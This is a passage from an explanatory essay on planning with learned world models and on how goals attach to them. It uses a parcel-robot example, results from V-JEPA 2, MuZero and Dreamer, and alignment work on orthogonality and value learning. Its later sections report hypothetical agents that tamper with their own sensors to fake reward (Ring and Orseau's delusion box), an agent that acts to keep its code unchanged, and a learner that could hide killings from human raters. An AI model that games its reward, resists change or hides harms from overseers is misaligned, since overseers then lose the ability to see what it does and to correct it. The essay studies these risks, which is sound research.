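A common way to do step 4 is the *cross-entropy method*. The planner generates candidate action sequences by drawing each number in an action from a bell curve, keeps the sequences with the best scores, and shifts and narrows the curves to fit them. Suppose the best move is 5 cm to the right. The first draws might range from 10 cm left to 10 cm right, the best of them might lie between 2 and 7 cm right, and the next draws would concentrate there.

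*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested this loop on real robot arms. Its developers first trained an encoder on a large collection of videos and images, then froze it. On top of it they trained a predictor, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The video came with the arm's movements but no information about tasks, rewards or success. The planner looks for the actions a₁…a_T that minimise

E(a₁…a_T) = ‖ P(a₁…a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

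Here s is the arm's position, z is the latent state of the current image, and z_g is the latent state of the goal image. P is the latent state that the model predicts after the T actions. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in P and those in z_g. The system has no policy and no reward function, so its task is defined only by the goal image.

The developers ran the arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task. The arms always reached the target position. They grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. They picked up the cup and put it down in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with the box in 65 per cent. Octo, a policy that had learned by copying demonstrations, completed the pick-and-place task in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box.

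The developers also tried the same planning method with Cosmos, a model that generates video. With Cosmos, the planner took 4 minutes on one graphics chip to choose an action, even though it tried only 80 action sequences in each of ten rounds. With V-JEPA 2's predictor, it tried 800 sequences per round and finished in 16 seconds. That is about 0.3 seconds per prediction for Cosmos and 0.002 for V-JEPA 2, which only has to predict a latent state. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. A slower world model lets the planner compare fewer action sequences in the same amount of time.

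Sixteen seconds per action is still slow. A pick-and-place trial took 18 steps, or almost five minutes of planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner also looked only one step ahead, and a step could move the gripper at most about 13 cm. This is a problem when the arm has to move a cup, because it must first fetch the cup, which may take it further from the position shown in the final goal picture. The developers therefore supplied two extra goal pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. Like the gate's value in the parcel example, these pictures made useful intermediate states score well in a one-step search.

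Looking further ahead is hard, according to *V-JEPA 2*, because prediction errors build up over a long rollout and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

### How MuZero searches a tree

Many of the sequences a planner tries begin with the same actions, so *Monte Carlo tree search* stores the possible futures as a branching tree. What the planner learns about an opening action then applies to every sequence that starts with it, and the planner can search mainly the promising branches.

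The best-known system to combine this search with a learned model is DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced. Instead of searching with the rules of each game, as AlphaZero did, MuZero learns three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

In MuZero, the function h turns past observations into an internal state. The function g, the world model, predicts the reward and the next internal state after an action. The function f supplies a policy p, which gives each action a probability, and a value v. Training shapes the internal state only to help predict rewards, values and good moves, so it doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board.

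One pass through the tree is a *simulation*, and it has three stages.

*Selection.* Starting from the present position, the search follows branches it has already stored. At each state s, it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) × [√ΣN(s,b) / (1 + N(s,a))] × [c₁ + log((ΣN(s,b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Q is the average value the search has found so far after this action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the policy's probability for the action. N is the number of times the search has tried the action, and ΣN is the sum of these counts over all the actions b available in that state. With MuZero's constants (c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652), the last bracket stays close to 1.25. The rule adds a bonus to each action's average value, and the bonus is large for actions that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried.

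Suppose the search has tried move A 15 times, with an average value of 0.6, and move B once, with a value of 0.5. The policy gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4. The search adds a bonus to each average, so A scores 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76 and B scores 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, and the search tries B next. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, and if its average stays at 0.5, the search goes back to A after seven more simulations.

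Expansion happens when the search reaches an action it hasn't tried. g predicts the next state and reward, and f predicts a policy and a value for that state. The search then adds the new state to the tree.

In the backup step, the search adds the new state's value to the rewards on the way there and uses the total to update the average Q of every action along the path. Because the value function estimates how the game will end, the search doesn't have to play on to checkmate.

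MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It then picks an action at random, weighted toward those it simulated most often. Training adjusts the policy to match how often each action was simulated, and the value function to match how the games turned out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that search gives the networks better examples to learn from, and the improved networks then make the next search better.

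MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go without knowing the rules, though it was told which moves were legal in the actual position, but not in the positions it imagined while planning. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, scoring higher than the best earlier system in 42 of them.

Extra planning time helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its time per move increased to 10 seconds, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well there even with a single simulation, when it chose its actions from the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy had absorbed the benefits of the search.

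### Dyna and Dreamer: practising in the model

An agent can plan in advance if its policy can learn from the results. The classic method is Sutton's Dyna, which dates from around 1990. A Dyna agent takes a step in the real world and uses the result to update its world model and its values or policy. It then starts from situations it remembers, tries actions in the model, and learns from the predicted results as if they had really happened. It can take many of these imagined steps for every real one.

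The parcel robot could do this overnight by simulating a thousand requests for the key. About half of the requests get it to the office, which yields 15 − 2 = 13, and the rest yield −2. The average is about 5.5, which the robot stores as the gate's value. In the morning, it uses that value to choose the short corridor without simulating any more requests.

According to Hamrick and colleagues, background planning needs less real experience than learning without a model, but the policy it produces is as brittle in unfamiliar situations as any other habit. Suppose the price of a key rises from 2 to 8. Asking is no longer worthwhile, so the gate's value drops to 0 and the long corridor becomes the better choice again. A robot that plans when it sets off will switch as soon as its table has the new price, while a robot with a stored policy will keep taking the short corridor until it has practised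 again.

The best-known modern successors to Dyna are the Dreamer agents, which practise in a learned latent space. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires gathering materials and crafting a series of tools. Dreamer learned to do it from 100 million steps in the game.

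Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). First, it learned to predict the video from the players' actions. Then it learned to copy the players and to predict the reward in each of 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. In the last phase, it practised inside its own world model. Each rollout started from a recorded moment, and the policy chose actions while the model predicted what followed. Training made an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function had predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. A penalty kept the policy close to human play.

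These rollouts are far too short to contain everything that follows from an action, so Dreamer 4 uses its value function to fill in the rest. It trains the value function towards the target

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁], with R_T = v_T at the end of the rollout

(leaving out a term that handles the end of an episode). The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout and how much to the value function's estimate v. The last part of the formula is the early stop, where the value estimate replaces whatever would have come after step T.

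Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. A policy that was built on Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model and learned by copying the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. The practice phase improved on copying alone, especially for the hardest items.

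Dreamer 4's world model generates 21 frames per second on a single H100 chip, about the speed of the game. Training took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips, but during play Dreamer 4 can choose an action without comparing possible futures. V-JEPA 2's planner does make that comparison, which takes 16 seconds for every action.

Dreamer 4 collected only seven diamonds in 1,000 games, even though it was following a fixed list of intermediate tasks that led up to the diamond. It may have needed this list because of the factor γ. Dreamer 4 uses γ = 0.997, so a reward 231 steps away, or less than 12 seconds at 20 steps per second, counts half as much as an immediate one. A diamond takes around 24,000 steps, and over that distance the reward shrinks to practically nothing. With the list of tasks, as with V-JEPA 2's extra pictures, people divided a long job into pieces that the agent could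 manage.

### Where planning helped MuZero

MuZero uses its search to produce examples for the policy to learn from, to choose actions while it gathers experience, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off to find out which mattered. They ran the tests on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, several maze and video games, and controlling simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

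| What the agent used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looked only one step ahead, for its learning examples) | 46.7 |
| Learning examples | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the test | 100 |

Searching helped mostly during training. In the final test, it added only a little in most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

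Deep search wasn't usually necessary either. In most tasks, agents that looked only two steps ahead during training learned policies about as good as those of agents that searched deeper, and they learned reasonable policies even in Go and Sokoban. The value function again makes up for the short search.

The value function can also be the weak point. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tries every action in turn, its scores fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. The new search reached states that the policy would normally avoid, where the value function had little training and was often wrong. The parcel robot had the same kind of problem when its table was perfect but it valued the gate at 0.

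Planning also didn't help much in new surroundings. In a small version of Pac-Man, agents trained on a few mazes did somewhat better on new ones if they could search with a perfect simulator. They still did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes, because the policy and value function guiding their search didn't fit the new layouts. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that simple planning may be enough for many tasks, and they suspected that popular test environments don't require much reasoning.

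These experiments date from 2020 and used agents that had practised the same task for a long time, so their policies had already learned much of what a search could find. Planners like V-JEPA 2's have no policy to use instead, so planning well over long horizons matters much more for them. Researchers have done a good deal of work in 2026 to improve it.

### Following the slope

Most learned world models are differentiable, like the modules in LeCun's design, so a planner can improve on random guesses by using gradients to adjust all the actions at once. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner as a state, such as a candidate plan or a set of bell curves, and a rule that repeatedly updates that state using the world model's predictions. This description fits both the gradient method and the cross-entropy method. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models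 for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that the cross-entropy method has to evaluate many more action sequences than a planner that follows gradients.

However, gradients have worked poorly over long horizons. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) explains why. To predict 50 steps ahead, a planner applies the model to its own output 50 times. If each application makes the effect of a small change 1.2 times as large, the effect of the first action grows about 9,000-fold. If the factor is 0.8, the effect almost disappears. Following the gradient can also leave the agent stuck. When a wall stands between the agent and its goal, every small change that brings the agent closer to the goal also takes it towards the wall.

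Their planner, GRASP, doesn't run the model from start to finish. It makes a guess at every intermediate state as well as every action, then reduces the mismatch between neighbouring guesses:

Σ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

where F is the world model. It can check all 50 steps at the same time, and no gradient has to pass through 50 copies of the model. Early plans may go straight through a wall, so GRASP adds random noise to the guessed states, which helps it find a way round. A further term pulls each predicted state towards the goal, and from time to time the planner runs an ordinary rollout to make sure that the steps fit together.

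Psenka and colleagues found that tiny, meaningless changes to a state could make the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step from almost anywhere. GRASP therefore uses the gradients for actions and blocks those that flow back through the model's input states. In tests, it succeeded up to 10 per cent more often than other planners, in less than half the computing time.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) uses gradients to refine the actions that a trained policy suggests. It also reuses earlier plans and penalises uncertain predictions. The paper claims to be the first to beat an equivalent planner that doesn't use gradients, though Psenka and colleagues also report better results than the cross-entropy method, which doesn't use them either.

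### Planning at several timescales

People usually plan a journey by deciding to catch a train and then working out how to get to the station, rather than by choosing each muscle movement. Dividing a plan like this reduces the search. Suppose a task takes 12 steps with five options at each, which gives 5¹², or about 244 million, possible sequences. If the planner first chooses among five options for each of three longer stages, it has 5³ = 125 outline plans to compare. Filling in the four steps of each stage separately adds 3 × 5⁴ = 1,875 sequences, for a total of 2,000.

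*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) applies this idea to V-JEPA 2 and two other world models. Its system, HWM, has one model that predicts a single step ahead and another that predicts over longer stretches. The long-range model takes *macro-actions*, which compress a series of movements into a few numbers (four, for the robot arm). The long-range planner looks for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The state that the long-range model predicts after the first macro-action becomes the target for the short-range planner, which works out the actual movements. Both levels plan again as new images arrive.

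HWM generates the intermediate goals that V-JEPA 2's developers had to supply as pictures. Given only a picture of the final goal, the original single-level planner never completed a pick-and-place task, while HWM succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with a cup and 60 per cent with a box. HWM also raised the success rate for opening and closing drawers from 30 to 70 per cent. Most of its failures were near misses or came from misjudging depth.

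HWM's advantage over the single-level planner grows with the length of the task. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, HWM raised the success rate from 84 to 89 per cent when the goal was 25 steps away, and from 17 to 61 per cent when it was 75 steps away. It could match or beat the single-level planner with up to a third of the computation.

Unlike Hamrick's agents, HWM also did well in mazes it hadn't seen in training. On the longest routes through these mazes, it reached the goal 83 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the single-level planner and 48 per cent for the best learned policy. A likely reason for the difference is that HWM measures the distance to a goal image in latent space, rather than relying on a policy or value function trained only on the old mazes.

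Distance in latent space can be misleading too. Suppose a four-legged robot has to reach a spot in a maze, and its goal is a picture of itself there. A detailed latent state includes the position of every leg, so the robot can seem far from its goal just because its legs are in a different pose. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each level of the hierarchy its own latent space. Each level learns to keep what it can predict over its own timescale. In the maze task, the higher levels lost most of the information about the legs, which move quickly, but kept the robot's position.

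With three levels, H-JEPA raised success in this maze from 18 to 73 per cent and used less computation for planning. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes and found that using more abstract latent spaces and dividing the task into stages work best together. With the more abstract spaces but no stages, success was between 21 and 31 per cent. With stages but one latent space throughout, as in HWM, success was a little over half of H-JEPA's. H-JEPA plans by following gradients at every level, which is easier when each level looks only a few steps ahead.

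More levels don't always help, and the three-level version did badly in Push-T. Zhang and colleagues think the recordings were too short, since the third level needs long clips and training could use only 58 per cent of the data available to a single-level model. They also applied H-JEPA to video of real robots, but only compared its plans with the recorded movements, so it hasn't yet been shown to control a robot.

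Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that a second level can make a planner worse. They added a long-range model on top of a small, finished world model, which they left unchanged. In Push-T with the goal 50 steps away, success fell from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent. When the researchers instead gave the lower level intermediate goals from real recordings, it succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time, so the problem was in the upper level, which searched freely among macro-actions and chose ones unlike any in its training data. Its plans seemed to end very close to the goal, but their first steps were poor targets for the lower level.

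Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to macro-actions similar to recorded ones, which raised the success rate to 48.7 per cent. The rate reached 64 per cent when the planner also made one list of intermediate goals at the start and did not revise it. This goes against the usual advice in model-predictive control to keep replanning. But when the goal was 75 steps away, keeping the original list succeeded only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 32.7 per cent for replanning.

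## How do goals and values attach to the model?

The parcel robot takes the short corridor when a delivered parcel is worth 15 and its planner looks two steps ahead. Suppose the next parcel contains medicine, and delivering it is worth 40. The robot keeps the same table and the same planner. The gate is now worth 0.5 × 40 − 2 = 18, and the corridors score:

short: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 18 − 1 = 32.4

long: 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 18 − 4 = 34.9

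Now the robot takes the long corridor. If it asks for the key whenever it meets the gate, it gets the parcel to the office 97.5 per cent of the time by the long corridor and 85 per cent of the time by the short one. The long corridor also uses 2.5 more units of battery on average, so it is the better choice only when a delivery is worth more than 2.5 ÷ 0.125 = 20 units of battery.

The table would be just as useful to someone who wanted the robot to fail. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 15 for stopping at the locked gate and nothing for reaching the office. The short corridor then scores 0.3 × 15 − 1 = 3.5 and the long one 0.05 × 15 − 4 = −3.25. The robot takes the short corridor, and if it meets the locked gate, it stops there instead of asking for a key.

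### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) claims that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

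Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible. Engineers who knew how to build a superintelligent machine might still find it hard to give it the goal they intended.

Critics object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that some goals are foolish or wrong and drop them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still predict and plan perfectly, which is all the thesis requires. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands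 them, an excellent planner might be unable to understand them fully.

Bostrom's reply depends on his narrow definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence includes knowing what is worth wanting can reject the definition, but rejecting it wouldn't stop a good planner from pursuing a terrible goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* finds some support for Bostrom's view in human history, where the ethics of very intelligent people don't seem to have depended much on their intelligence.

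The robot example supports only a small part of the thesis. The robot used one model and one planner for three goals, and changing the goal changed what it did. But the robot's designers wrote the goal as a separate number, and a system that learns its goal and its model together may not keep them separate. For example, MuZero's internal state may lack information that a different goal would require, because training suited it to MuZero's own rewards.

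A planner can only pursue goals that concern something its model represents. If the parcel robot's owner wants the parcel to arrive dry, the robot can't plan for that, because its table has no entry for rain.

### Reward and value

The robot's reward function sets the 15 for a delivery. The 5.5 for the locked gate is a value, which the robot worked out from the reward and the table. A value can be wrong. If the robot had stored 9 for the gate, a few hundred requests for the key would show that the number was too high, but no number of requests could show that 15 is the wrong reward for a delivery.

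LeCun's design keeps these two kinds of number in separate parts of the cost module, the hard-wired *intrinsic cost* and the trainable critic. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) say that culture, norms and other people influence the agent by changing the critic. According to Meta AI, the intrinsic cost can also penalise breaking rules that the designers have built in. LeCun (2022) said in a lecture that the critic can also supply subgoals. For example, a child who dislikes being scolded might learn to avoid a vase, although no hard-wired drive concerns vases.

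Stored values go out of date when rewards change, as happened when the price of a key rose. Psychologists use similar changes to distinguish habits from planning in animals.

Two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth, have debated whether a person's values are part of their world model. In Byrnes's account, which resembles LeCun's, a fixed reward function trains a learned value function, and the planner uses the value function to score its options. He places the world model in the brain's cortex and the value function in the striatum, a deeper structure. An adult's world model may also contain a description of their own values, but he says this description is not the values themselves, just as the brain's representation of an arm is not the arm.

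Wentworth proposed that people learn a model of their reward signal, and that their values are one hidden variable inside it. The same model can contain other causes of reward, so someone can believe that heroin would produce a large reward without believing that it is good. This would explain why they don't want to take it.

Byrnes asked what connects that variable, rather than some other one, to the person's decisions, and what happens if the model contains no such variable. Wentworth answered that the part of the model concerned with values probably has a good deal of built-in structure, though he was unsure of the details. He also conceded that whatever directly drives people's decisions can't be their values or their estimate of them, because people sometimes do things they know at the time go against their values.

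Byrnes's account can also explain why a person refuses heroin, so the example doesn't show which account is right. A planner scores possible futures with its current values. If a person has never taken heroin, no reward from it has trained their value function, and a future as an addict can score very badly. But Byrnes's account has the advantage of specifying which part drives the decision.

### Goals about what the sensors show

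The parcel robot needs some way to tell that it has delivered a parcel. Suppose it earns 15 whenever its camera shows the office. It could use one unit of battery to tape a photograph of the office over the lens and score 14, which is more than the 11.15 it expects from taking the short corridor.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this problem with idealised agents modelled on AIXI. They gave each agent a *delusion box*, a device between the world and its senses. As part of every action, the agent chooses a program d for the box, and it then observes

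oₜ = d(oᵉₜ)

where oᵉₜ is what the world sent and oₜ is what reaches the agent. At first the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau argued, without full proofs, that three of their four kinds of agent would use it.

- The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives its reward as part of its observation, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- The *goal-seeking agent* has to reach a goal that its designers defined by what it observes, and it prefers to reach it early. It feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
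- The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It makes the box produce something easy to predict. (This needs an agent that can act on its own inputs, unlike the predictors that some researchers want to build without any goals.)
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* wants observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It already knows what its own program will show it, so it leaves the box alone most of the time.

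The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to start using it. If the agent would earn an average of r̄ per step without the box, it starts using the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For an agent earning 0.6 per step, this threshold is about 71 per cent. Exploring the world can raise the probability as high as necessary, so a better world model makes this failure more likely.

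A deluded agent can still act in the world. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose environment could rewrite their code. In a simple case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only goal was to keep its code unchanged, since any change might end the stream of perfect rewards.

The planner in V-JEPA 2 could also count a goal as reached if the robot taped a photograph of it to the camera, because the planner only compares what the camera shows with a goal picture. The robot arm never did this, but its planner considered only short movements of the gripper, and its model had learned from ordinary video of an arm at work.

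### Goals about what the model infers

The robot's designers could reward it for where its model places the parcel instead of for what its camera shows. The model would predict that taping a photograph over the lens would not move the parcel, so the trick would score −1.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes agents that have to learn their models. The agent first infers a model from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard drew the idea from his own motives. He cared about his dogs while they were out of sight, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting in the kitchen. A film he watched gave him false information about the world, but he recognized it as make-believe, so it didn't affect his view of how the dogs were.

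His worked example is a world of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent's sensors show s and v but not r. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of r and v was true, except that 1 per cent of the time this result is reversed. The agent scores 1 when it guesses r correctly and 0 when it doesn't. It can also overwrite its sensors with any readings it chooses, which gives it a delusion box.

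The designers don't know in advance what the agent's model will look like, so they describe the goal as guessing "the environment variable that is not observed". After a training period, the agent has very probably learned the rules above, and r matches the description. An agent that has just seen s knows what r will be at the next step. If it overwrites its sensors, it loses track of s, the 1 per cent exceptions build up, and the accuracy of its guesses falls towards chance. The agent leaves its sensors alone because its model predicts this fall in accuracy.

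Hibbard notes that he gives examples rather than a general proof. The argument also depends on random changes in the world. Without them, an agent that had learned the rules could predict r forever and would lose nothing by blinding itself. The designers' description may match several variables in the learned model, or none. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short later note on the same proposal, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

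### When the model's concepts change

One advantage of a goal about sensor readings is that it keeps its meaning no matter how the model changes. For example, "the camera shows the office" means the same thing after the robot revises its map. A goal about the model's own variables can lose its meaning when a revision removes those variables.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the set of things that its model treats as existing. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The new model predicts better than the old one, but the agent can no longer calculate how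 well it is doing.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then apply the old goal. If U is the old utility function and φ is the translation, the new utility function is U(φ(state)). φ may give a mixture, such as an even chance of either of two old states. To find φ, a program also looks for a translation from old states to new ones. It adjusts both translations until predicting an action's result directly in either model gives nearly the same answer as translating the state into the other model, predicting the result there and translating back.

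He tried this on an agent in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation the program found matched the two ends with the old ends, and the squares next to them with their old counterparts. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

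The method gives an odder result if the old goal was to stand on the second square from the left. It assigns the middle square about half the goal's value, even though the designers may have chosen the goal for a reason, such as a light switch on the wall, that makes the middle square worthless. The translation preserves only the structure of the old model, which may not have included that reason. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models.

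John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a similar difficulty between two minds. Suppose an AI system is meant to help a person get what they value. People value things like trees, friends and other people's happiness, which are hidden variables in their own world models. They want these things to be real, not just to believe that they are. For example, someone may want a missing friend to be living happily even if they never find out. But the AI system has a different world model, which may not contain the same variables, as in Wentworth's extreme case of a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

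He explains why some obvious ways for the system to learn what people value fail. If it asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, they will give a low rank to worlds with mass graves in the news. They won't notice killings that no picture shows, so the system may learn to keep mass killings out of the news. If it asks people to rank its possible actions instead, they would have to predict the results themselves, and some actions won't fit their concepts. Nobody before modern science, for example, could have given a sensible opinion on genetic engineering. The system also can't learn from watching people how much they care about strangers whose lives they can't affect.

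If the system plans with the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes about the world, but if it plans with its own, the person's values may not refer to anything in it. Wentworth thinks many concepts can be translated between the two models. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien would find the concept useful because examining one tree tells you a lot about others. "Ghost" doesn't match any such pattern. People who stop believing in ghosts usually decide for themselves what to do with their wish to please them. They might drop it, or turn it into respect for the memory of the dead. A good translation may therefore depend on the person's other values as well as on the two models.

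Hibbard, de Blanc and Wentworth all tie goals more closely to the model than the orthogonality thesis might suggest. The agent's preferences are defined in terms of what its model represents, but the model doesn't determine which outcome is better.

### Preferences written as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, puts the goal inside the predictive model. In this theory, an agent's preferences are predictions about what it will observe. For example, people predict that their body temperature will be about 37 °C. When they feel cold, the sensation doesn't match the prediction, and they can remove the mismatch by putting on a coat.

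In the simplest case, where the agent can see the state exactly, it chooses the plan π with the lowest

G(π) = Σₒ q(o | π) log [ q(o | π) / p(o) ]

Here q(o | π) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows plan π, and p(o) is the probability of o under the agent's preferences. G is zero when the two distributions match. When part of the state is hidden, another term penalises plans that lead to ambiguous observations.

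Suppose the parcel robot ignores its battery and "predicts" a successful delivery with probability 0.99. The short corridor, where 85 per cent of parcels arrive, has a G of 0.28, and the long one, where 97.5 per cent arrive, has a G of 0.008. The robot takes the long corridor because its G is lower, and an ordinary planner would make the same choice. If the robot predicts success with probability 0.8, the short corridor has the lower G (0.008, compared with 0.14) because 85 per cent is closer to 80, so the robot chooses the corridor that loses more parcels. An agent whose goal is written as a prediction tries to match its preferences rather than get as much as it can, although the difference almost disappears when the preferences are strong.

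The claim that goals and beliefs are the same thing seems to conflict with the formula for G, which contains two different distributions. A programmer can change p, the goals, without changing q, the beliefs, just as the value of a delivery rose from 15 to 40 while the table stayed the same. Programs based on active inference usually store preferences and transition probabilities in separate tables.

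Goals and ordinary predictions also have to respond differently to errors. If a robot predicts that a corridor is clear and finds it blocked, it should change the prediction. If a person predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and feels cold, they should keep the prediction and find a coat. For an agent to have goals at all, some of its predictions must resist revision when the evidence contradicts them. LeCun gives the intrinsic cost the same protection. Defenders of active inference can answer that, in a brain, this resistance may vary by degree across the whole model, with no boundary around the goals. Rewriting rewards as probabilities can't settle whether brains work this way.

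### What behaviour can't reveal

Even if goals and planning are separate parts, an observer can't work out a person's goals by watching what they do without making further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Someone who has the robot's table and sees the robot take the long corridor can't tell how much it values a delivery. The robot may value a delivery at 40 and plan two steps ahead. But as the last section showed, a robot that values a delivery at 15 also takes the long corridor if it looks only one step ahead and forgets about the key. Both robots would ask for the key if they were at the gate, so they behave identically everywhere in this small world. The observer could tell them apart by changing the length of the corridors. But no change could distinguish a robot from a copy that has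 all its rewards reversed and always picks the action with the lowest score, because the two reversals cancel out.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a person's behaviour as p(R) = π, where p is the planner that turns the reward function R into the policy π. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, since a planner can ignore the reward and still produce the policy. This is true even if an observer knows the environment perfectly and can predict everything the person will do. An observer who acts on the wrong reward function could lose at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

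Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, doesn't help here because the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that they plan perfectly and want to do exactly what they do at every moment. Once the policy is known, each takes only a few lines of code, so it is about as short as an explanation of the policy can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward predicts the same behavior and adds almost nothing to the length.

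A sensible account of a person's goals has to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes the sensible account longer than the useless ones.

A machine may be able to infer what people want even though people make mistakes. People regularly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or an ordinary mistake, and a machine could start from some of the same assumptions. Its conclusions about human goals would then depend partly on what its designers considered reasonable.

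The theorem also concerns only what an observer can learn from behaviour, so it doesn't show that goals and planning are the same thing inside the agent. An engineer could read the parcel robot's program to see whether it contains a 15 or a 40, and whether the search runs for one step or two. No one wrote such a number into the human brain, so a neuroscientist would first have to decide which activity counts as the goal, and Byrnes and Wentworth disagreed about where to look.

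## What happens when the planner relies on a faulty model?

An engineer can read the parcel robot's goal in its program but can't tell from the program whether the robot's table is accurate. Suppose a delivery is again worth 15, but the staff stopped handing out gate keys last month. The table still lists a 0.5 chance that a request for a key will succeed.

The robot plans as before. It expects 11.15 from the short corridor and 10.525 from the long one, so it takes the short one. On three trips in ten it meets the locked gate, spends 2 units of battery on asking for a key, and gets nothing. Its average score is

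0.7 × 15 − 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 8.9

It would have averaged 9.5 if it had never asked. The long corridor would have given it 10.25 without asking, or 10.15 with.

The single wrong number raises the gate's value by 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. The short corridor leads to the gate 30 per cent of the time, so the error adds 2.25 to its score, but only 0.375 to the score of the long corridor, which leads there 5 per cent of the time. The planner chose the short corridor, whose score the error had raised more.

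### Why planners find errors

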